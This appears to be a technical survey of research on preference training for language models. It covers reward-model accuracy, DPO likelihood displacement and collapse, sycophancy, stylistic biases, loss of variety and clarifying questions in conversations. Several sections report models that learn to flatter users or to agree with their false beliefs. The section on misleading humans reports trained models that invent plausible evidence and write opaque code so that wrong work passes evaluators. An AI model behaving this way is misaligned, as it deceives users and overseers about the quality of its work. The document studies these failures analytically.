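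A reward model's score also depends on which replies the benchmark contains. One trained only on pairs from UltraFeedback ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but 59% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's replies, ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would rank the first model higher, though Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor at training policies.

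Work from 2026 also mostly suggests that a reward model's ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts accuracy for how much harm each ranking error does in training. The adjusted measure usually predicts the trained policy's quality better, but the correlation can still be weak. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judge models with similar benchmark accuracy. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other got much worse even as its reward rose. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares benchmark rankings of reward models with rankings of the policies trained with them. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was at most 0.37 on Spearman's measure and 0.48 on another. This evidence is weak because all the Spearman values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison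 included only six reward models.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provides the main result on the other side. Accuracy was the best predictor among the measures it tried, and its evaluations had a correlation of 0.77 with performance after training. The findings on both sides are compatible if accuracy is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models. Among several decent ones, high accuracy on other models' replies is a weak guide to which will train the best policy.

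### How the preferred reply can become less likely

DPO can also fail on the very replies that annotators compared. Its loss falls whenever the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Take a prompt with three possible replies, and set $\lambda$ to 1:

| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Reply nobody compared | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
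| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 72% | 12% | 16% | 0.15 |
| Another possible result | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.15 |

The chosen reply ends up six times as likely as the rejected one in both results, so the loss is the same. In the last row, though, the policy produces the chosen reply less often than before, and usually produces a reply no annotator saw.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen reply's probability during preference training *likelihood displacement*. It does little harm if the replies that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, but they can also have the opposite meaning. In one experiment, they used DPO to train small language models on a single prompt, which asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the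 probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" gained.

This happens because of how language models compute probabilities. Before each token, the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the better that vector lines up with the hidden state, the more likely the token is. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two words share, such as a negative meaning, and what remains may line up better with "Yes".

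The same thing can happen with full replies. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented the drop by removing the training pairs whose two replies had the most similar hidden states. This worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen reply.

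### A shift that the ranking loss barely registers

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) showed how far displacement can go. The main run trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four replies about driving, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The loss scored each reply by its average log-probability per token and pushed the model to order the replies correctly.

On 600 unseen lists, the trained model ranked the best reply first 99.5% of the time. But when it had to write, 96% of its samples were degenerate, nearly all of them repeating the meaningless token "textt". Using rejected replies, Li and colleagues also found that 89% of the probability that training took away from the original model's predictions had moved to that token.

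The hidden states had shifted in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected replies. In four runs that collapsed, this shift alone lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both kinds of reply, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A drop of 15 divides a probability by more than three million. The loss does almost nothing to counteract the shift because it depends on the difference.

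Adding a constant to every score a reward model gives for a prompt is harmless, because the ranking stays the same. But here the scores are the policy's own log-probabilities. Since probabilities must add up to 1, making all the compared replies less likely makes other outputs more likely.

Li and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the collapse in four ways:

- They added only the shared shift to the original model's hidden states. The token that later took over became the top prediction at nearly every position of the rejected replies. Adding only the rest of the change, which differs between positions, rarely did this.
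- They subtracted the shift from the rejected replies' hidden states when computing the loss, so that growing it no longer lowered those replies' scores. The main run then did not collapse. The shift still grew, but it no longer favoured a single token.
- They added the trained shift to an untrained copy of the model, which then repeated the token on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect. When they removed the part of the shift that pointed at that token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
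- They subtracted half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores while it was writing. Degenerate samples fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts, although the model still didn't give answers in the required format.

The researchers repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for up to six times as many steps. Fourteen of the models collapsed. Twelve of these moved most of the displaced probability to a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, two were trained for at most three times the original length.

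### Better ranking and worse samples

Driving lists are an unusual kind of data, so Li and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback in 17 different runs. Two public reward models then compared each trained model's replies to 300 unseen prompts with the original model's replies. The trained models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to win these comparisons less often, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79 for the two reward models.

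The table shows some of these runs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. The original Llama-2-7B ranks 60% of pairs correctly.

| Training loss | Pairs ranked correctly | Wins over original model (two judges) | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63% | 68%, 67% | 3% |
| Ordinary DPO, three times the training | 64% | 66%, 65% | 1% |
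| Per-token ranking, as in the main run | 68% | 25%, 6% | 99% |
| SimPO | 67% | 7%, 3% | 0.7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, three times the training | 76% | 7%, 4% | 80% |

The correlation doesn't mean that learning to rank makes a model write badly. The runs used different losses, and the ones that ranked best had also moved the most probability away from the original model's likely tokens. The judges are themselves reward models and can make mistakes on strange text, but the shorter SimPO run produced strings of unrelated words, which even a crude judge could reject.

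A cleaner comparison used SimPO's official settings to train a model that had already learned to answer questions. After the shorter run, the model ranked 67% of pairs correctly, up from 62%, and its replies beat the starting model's on 63% to 65% of prompts. After three times as much training, it ranked 75% of pairs correctly, but its replies won on only 33% to 34% of prompts. It never got stuck repeating one token, so a developer who checked only for repetition would have missed the decline.

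Ordinary DPO did not collapse in any of these tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to how large the gap between the two replies must be before each loss nearly stops pushing them apart. For the per-token ranking loss, the average log-probabilities must differ by about 42 per token. The gap is 2.4 for SimPO and about 0.3 for ordinary DPO, because DPO adds up the difference over the whole reply. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. The 14 out of 17 result therefore comes from a loss that pushes replies much further apart than DPO or SimPO do at their usual settings.

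### What reduces the damage

For objectives that require large gaps, Li and colleagues combined three changes. They kept the shift from affecting the loss, penalized its size or its effect on the vocabulary, and added a term that raises the probability of the chosen reply. None of the four models trained this way collapsed, though each trained for at least as long as it had taken to collapse without the changes. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed between 94% and 96%. At six times the original training length, some of the displaced probability moved in ways these changes didn't block.

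Preventing collapse wasn't enough to make the writing good. On UltraFeedback, the full recipe won 65% of prompts according to one judge, and the chosen-reply term alone won 64%. Hiding and penalizing the shift without that term won only 17%. The term therefore accounted for most of the benefit on UltraFeedback, although on the driving data it had left 71% of the displaced probability on one rare token.

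None of these changes provides the model with information about replies that nobody compared. To get that information, someone has to judge what the policy now writes. In the example with A, B and C, a developer who sampled from the policy during training would soon come across C, and one comparison with A could show that C's score was far too high.

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) compare replies during training, using a judge model that learned from 261,760 human comparisons. The judge compares each new reply with a reference answer, in both orders, and the reward is the estimated probability that the new reply is better. A reply identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5. Once a reply clearly beats the reference, further improvement adds almost nothing to the reward, so the policy gains less from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The paper reports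 better results than standard RLHF on internal and public tests.

But the judge learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, so it can still be wrong about replies unlike those. Correcting it takes new labels on the policy's latest replies, and each further round of training can lead the policy to write replies unlike the newly labeled ones too.

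## Which habits do comparison labels leave in a model's answers?

A policy can also pick up bad habits from the ordinary replies that annotators did compare. A comparison records which reply the annotator preferred but not why. If preferred replies also tend to be longer, more flattering or more familiar, training may reinforce those features along with whatever made the replies good.

The comparison format doesn't cause all of these habits. Annotators who like flattery will probably also give flattering replies high marks when they rate them one at a time, so those ratings would probably produce much the same habit.

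### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when it is wrong or unsupported. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training makes sycophancy more common. They sort replies to prompts in which the user holds a false belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

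Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means that 62% of annotators prefer the agreeing reply. The exact solution to the penalized reward objective then gives these results:

| Strength of the penalty, $\lambda$ | Share of replies that agree |
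|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

A modest majority among annotators can therefore become near-unanimity in the policy.

The general result covers any set of scores. Let $A$ be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. In the exact solution, each reply's multiplier is $e^{r/\lambda}$, so the share of agreeing replies changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A(x,y),\ e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\big)$$

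Agreement becomes more common exactly when, among the replies the starting model would write, agreeing replies have a larger average multiplier than correcting ones. If $p$ is the starting share of agreeing replies, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers for agreeing and correcting replies, the covariance between agreement and the multiplier is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, dividing this covariance by the average multiplier gives an increase of $0.16 \times 0.65 / 1.13 \approx 0.09$, which raises the share of agreeing replies from 20% to 29%.

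When the penalty is strong, each multiplier is close to $1 + r/\lambda$, and only the average scores matter. Agreement then becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing replies score −0.5 and the other 5% score 4. Agreeing replies score lower on average, and their share falls slightly with $\lambda = 10$, from 20% to 19.7%, but rises to 45% with $\lambda = 1$.

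The score gap comes only from annotators' choices between an agreeing reply and a correction. If scores can represent the annotators' preferences, the gap in mean scores equals the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing reply, averaged over these pairs. Otherwise, the gap is still positive if this average is positive and large enough compared with the reward model's errors on the same pairs.

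Annotators can prefer agreement in most pairs without producing an average gap in its favour, because a few blatant falsehoods that nearly everyone rejects can offset many mild preferences for it. For example, if they choose the agreeing reply by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average log-odds of choosing agreement are −0.11.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts.

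The researchers then sampled several replies from an ordinary instruction-trained model and kept the one with the highest reward score. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose in the groups where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. This partly follows from the design, because reward scores both defined the groups and selected the replies. But the researchers had measured the reward gap on another model's replies, so the result shows that the gap carries over between models.

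### Is the comparison to blame for sycophancy?

Most of this mechanism does not depend on the label format. The covariance formula applies to any reward, including one learned from ratings, so raters who like agreement would cause the same drift. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

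One drawback of comparisons here is that annotators can't reject both replies. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 90% of the time, both replies will agree with it in 81% of randomly drawn pairs. That leaves fewer useful comparisons, although it doesn't by itself push the scores towards agreement.

An annotator who shares the user's misconception will think the reply that agrees with the user is the accurate one. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, as on public sites where users vote on answers to their own questions.

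They also derive a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of each agreeing reply when the user's belief is false:

$$\kappa(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example, the penalty is exactly 0.5, and the policy goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. In the example with a few very high scores, the penalty is about 1.2 when $\lambda = 1$, even though agreeing replies score lower on average. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalized policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. A simpler version uses one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

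The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model started with. It also requires someone to determine which beliefs are false and which replies endorse them, which is hard when a reply endorses a belief only by mentioning some things and omitting others. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several replies.

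### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured stylistic habits using pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here included praising the user's question. A language model rewrote a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing two rewritten versions kept the general effects of rewriting from being mistaken for effects of the feature.

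Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the majority human judgment on an average of 39.4% of pairs, not far below the 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%.

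These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. For most features, people could call a tie, and the researchers counted ties as not preferring the exaggerated version. Reward models almost never give two replies exactly the same score, so their results included almost no ties.

People preferred lists about as often as the reward models did, so that habit reflects a real taste. But the reward models preferred jargon far more often than people did when little else about the reply changed. The training data may explain this difference. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind all four reward models, annotators chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one reply contained it. Experts may use more technical terms and also give better answers. The label doesn't record whether the annotator liked the terms or the better answer, so a reward model can learn to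 reward the jargon itself.

A single overall rating would have the same weakness, since it also gives no reasons. The comparison format may add to the problem. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, irrelevant rewrites swayed language-model judges far more often when the judges compared replies than when they rated them. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people only for comparisons, so their results can't show whether people would be less swayed when rating replies.

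Their remedy was to add more comparisons. They took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, such as jargon or vagueness, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing reply, and kept the original winner. The reward models then learned from many examples in which the worse reply had the feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
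| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed. The remedy assumes that each feature is bad, so it made matters worse for lists. Nobody asked whether the rewritten losing reply had improved.

The figure for sycophancy is harder to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the reward models had preferred sycophantic replies slightly less often than people did, and the new data lowered that preference further, which widened the gap from people. Human preference is a poor standard if the aim is to reduce sycophancy.

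### When every user gets the same answer

If a million people ask a model for a joke, it would be better if they didn't all get the same one, even if it's good. An annotator who sees one or two replies can't judge the variety across all the replies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an extreme case. When a prompt called for every option to be equally likely, instruction-trained models gave the same option more than 94% of the time, though each answer was acceptable on its own.

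Comparison labels that take no account of variety don't necessarily remove it from a model's answers. If annotators like five jokes equally, the jokes get equal scores. The exact solution to the training objective then keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, so one joke can come to dominate only if something favours it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators prefer text that feels familiar. They use the starting model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a reply is, and write the reward as

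$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. Here $u$ is the reply's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for typical text. Putting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\lambda\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

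Among equally useful replies, any positive $\alpha$ makes the common ones more common. If the starting model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the first joke's share rises to 66% when $\gamma$ is 2 and to 92% when $\gamma$ is 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested for a preference for typical text using 6,874 pairs of replies from the HelpSteer dataset that annotators had rated equally correct. Replies that a base model found more probable got higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. HelpSteer's annotators had rated each reply separately, so the preference does not depend on comparing replies.

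The replies in each pair were matched only on correctness, so the more probable reply may also have been clearer or better organized. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. The estimates support the claim that $\alpha$ is positive, but they don't show how large $\gamma$ is in real training.

### How much sameness comes from comparisons?

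A model can lose most of its variety before it learns from any comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, write poems. On a scale with a maximum of 100%, the base model's variety was 45.4%. It fell to 20.8% after training on example replies, then roughly halved to 10.8% after DPO, which trains the model on comparisons.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through training. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The "Think" models learned from example replies by only two other models, while the "Instruct" models then learned from a broader mix. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety.

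| Model line | Example replies | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

DPO reduced variety much more in the line that had more variety before DPO. The two lines used somewhat different comparisons, so this isn't a clean test of how the earlier stage affects DPO. Still, both lines ended with about the same variety, which makes it hard to attribute the loss to comparisons alone.

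Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that less than 10% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers, although by another measure the correct programs had become more alike in structure. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained.

Creative writing shows most clearly that pairwise comparisons can miss a loss of variety. In a set of 16 stories, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and the fully trained Think and Instruct models about 2.6. Yet an LLM judge comparing one pair at a time preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

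Two other papers also point to causes besides annotators' taste. *TMS* (2026) finds that training on a single reference answer per problem reduces the variety of a model's answers in mathematics, while reinforcement learning on the model's own answers preserves much more of it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing average reward. If two answers earn the same reward, a policy can stop giving one of them without lowering its average. This can't be the full explanation either, since the Olmo models trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. But those models were also much less accurate than the others, so they may have changed less.

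Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that training on examples need not make a model's answers less varied. They trained four language models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents repeated one another. After training on enough survey answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' answers started out more varied than people's and became less varied with training.

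A large sample of people's answers shows how often a model should give each one. If 30% of respondents give an answer, a model trained on their answers learns to give it about 30% of the time. Comparisons can't provide that percentage, however many are collected, because each one records only which of two answers is better.

Comparison labels can also miss what annotators want when the replies on offer are too alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies that expressed different values. People's choices varied widely within each country, but 21 language models answering in English nearly always expressed secular and individualist values. Only 15% of four-reply sets sampled from a single model included a reply with traditional values, so annotators who wanted such a reply usually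 couldn't choose it.

Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised that share to 60%. Training methods also learned people's differing preferences much better from these sets than from replies sampled independently from 21 models, even when one model wrote the whole set. The comparison format does contribute to sameness here, but the remedy is to give annotators more varied replies to compare.

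### Wrong answers that look right

Annotators can only penalize the errors and reward the virtues they notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by today's standards. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

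The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from people's judgements of single answers with their arguments, and the other from public votes between two chatbot replies. The programming reward depended on only the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple ones.

New evaluators then judged the models' work, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The last two columns show how often they accepted work as correct on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

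| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of single answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Votes between two replies | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the answers from the model trained on judgements of single answers, which is worse than guessing.

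Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because evaluators earned more for correct judgements and used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models were trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

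Wrong answers became more convincing by about the same amount whether the reward came from single judgements (24.1 points) or from comparisons (23.5 points). The annotators who made the single judgements had no time limit, so more time alone did not prevent the problem. The problem was that both rewards checked whether an answer looked right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

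### Can more comparisons remove sycophancy?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. Whether one reply is better than another depends on accuracy, tone, fit with the user's purpose and other qualities, and a comparison reduces them all to a single choice. Replies that agree with the user often have these qualities, so a model learns to agree. Cheng proposes teaching models mainly what not to do, because errors are discrete and people can check them one at a time. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no new experiments.

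The claim is right about collecting more of the same data. If 62% of annotators prefer the agreeing reply, a million more comparisons from similar people will only make that estimate more precise, and training will reproduce the same score gap.

Comparison labels don't always encourage sycophancy. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, if annotators favour corrections strongly enough, the reward does too, and optimizing it reduces sycophancy. They also found reward models that already favoured the correction on most prompts. The comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues added also made reward models less likely to favour sycophantic replies. Annotators who check the facts before choosing could supply comparisons that reward correction, but this would cost more.

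Replacing human annotators with a language model may not help. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on explicit rules or AI supervision could avoid annotators' biases. But the three LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

Prohibitions work best when the error is easy to recognize. Cheng cites the finding that penalizing wrong answers alone can match standard reinforcement learning in mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Sycophancy is harder to prohibit, because "Yes, you're right" is a good reply only when the user is right. The penalty in the reward formula is a rule against endorsing false beliefs, so applying it requires somebody to know which beliefs are false.

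Cheng also argues that with enough prohibitions, nearly any remaining reply will be acceptable, though the paper concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences. Sameness is another exception, because a joke or a character called Elara is a fault only when it is repeated across replies, and a rule about individual replies can't detect that.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested such rules on 20 language models as part of a study of 44,782 stories. Banning the models' favourite names led the models to repeat other names, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. In a different method, the model wrote the story with blanks for the names, proposed several sets of names with probabilities, and chose among them using a running count of names in earlier stories.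 This reduced the chance that two characters from different parts of the collection shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from proposing several sets of names, and the running count roughly halved the remaining repetition.

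## What happens when one reply is judged but the task is a whole conversation?

Annotators usually read a conversation up to some point and choose between candidates for the next reply. The user also needs the rest of the conversation to go well and any advice in it to work, but a reply's effects on these appear only after the annotator has judged it.

Suppose many people ask a chatbot when the football season starts, and 60% of them mean American football while 40% mean soccer. The chatbot can guess American football or ask which sport the user means. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer is worth 0, and the extra exchange subtracts 0.1.

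| Reply | Average value when judged at once | Average value of the finished conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess American football | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask which sport | 0, because it contains no answer yet | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

The guess wins if annotators judge the reply by itself, and the question wins if they judge the finished conversation.

Asking isn't always better. If 95% of users meant American football, guessing would be worth 0.95. If users could easily correct a wrong guess and lost only 0.2 by doing so, guessing would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The model also has to use what the user tells it. If it answers correctly only 65% of the time after asking, asking is worth 0.55, less than guessing.

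Collecting judgments at the end of the conversation may not help if each user only says which version they preferred. The 60% who meant American football get 1 from the guess and 0.9 from the question, so they still choose the guess. Comparisons don't record how much more the other 40% gain from the question.

### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference labels teach models to guess, because annotators can't see where a clarifying question would lead. They tested another kind of label on short factual questions from Google searches. Annotators had often given different answers to the same question, and the researchers treated each answer as the one a simulated user wanted.

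A model wrote six clarifying questions for each search. The simulated users replied to them, and a second model then gave final answers. The researchers ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got the answer they wanted, and trained the first model on these rankings with DPO. For comparison, they ranked the same questions with a public reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

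The table shows results on 1,960 test questions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the expected answers and adds fewer wrong ones.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with further training on single-reply rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
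| Asks, with further training on final-answer rankings | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Final-answer rankings added 5 to 7 points to the scores of models trained on examples, while single-reply rankings added at most 2.4 points and slightly lowered Llama 3's score. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the final-answer rankings also used the reference answers, which the reward model did not have.

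The simulated users knew the reference answers too, and the researchers discarded a user's reply only if it contained the answer outright. Asking helped even on questions with a single reading, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9. Some of that gain may have come from hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

The models were also poor at deciding when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the questions it answered directly were chosen at random.

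*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tests more cleanly whether it matters when a reply is judged. The method simulates the next few turns after a reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and rewards the reply for how the conversation turns out. The reward combines task success, brevity and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. On a document-editing task, the same three measures worked less well when the researchers applied them to the reply immediately.

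One of their coding examples closely matches the football case. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated a reply that guessed what the user wanted above one that asked. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, since the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. Rewards calculated by looking two or three turns ahead were much higher for the question.

Training gave Llama-3.1-8B modest gains in absolute terms. Compared with the same model merely told to ask questions, the trained version raised the pass rate of its code from 11.0% to 13.0% and its accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

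Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write documents with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the newly trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Some participants complained that the new model asked for information they had already given.

### When instructions arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models perform when users explain a task gradually. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The first piece gave the general request, and each later piece added one detail. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic.

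Models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction was spread over several turns than when they received it all at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their score when all the pieces arrived in one message. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Across ten runs of the same instruction, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the details, then built on their own wrong assumptions. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with full instructions.

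Labels on single replies could encourage this habit of answering too early. But Laban and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary their training, so their results can't show that the labels caused the habit.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the test to multi-step factual questions. The ten models they tested lost 17% on average when answering from memory and 11.7% when they could search documents.

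In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users also changed details and switched tasks. After six such steps, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on primary-school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing software. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84% on the software tasks. There were only 50 of these, so GPT-5.5 solved three fewer and Gemini one fewer. Three other models scored zero on them, and Tack and colleagues report that several models used up their allowed tool calls.

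The mathematics result is harder to interpret. All nine models ended between 73.5% and 83%, although their ability on the other tasks varied widely. Some problems may have become unclear when the researchers turned them into conversations.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that advanced models ask poor clarifying questions when a programming request is incomplete. Models that reason at length write better code from complete instructions but don't ask much better questions. In *FinInteract* (2026), the older GPT-4o asked questions about ambiguous financial queries in 99% of cases, but 87% of its errors were refusals to commit to an answer, so asking can be worse than guessing for a model like that.

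Tests of single replies predict a good deal about whole conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for undesirable behaviour such as flattery. Its ranking of models by their opening replies had a correlation of 0.73 with its ranking by replies throughout real conversations. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th in the longer test, partly because they flattered users far more often there. Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth.

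### Judging advice after seeing the result

With advice, the delay can extend well past the end of the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot that knew the features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask which products met it.

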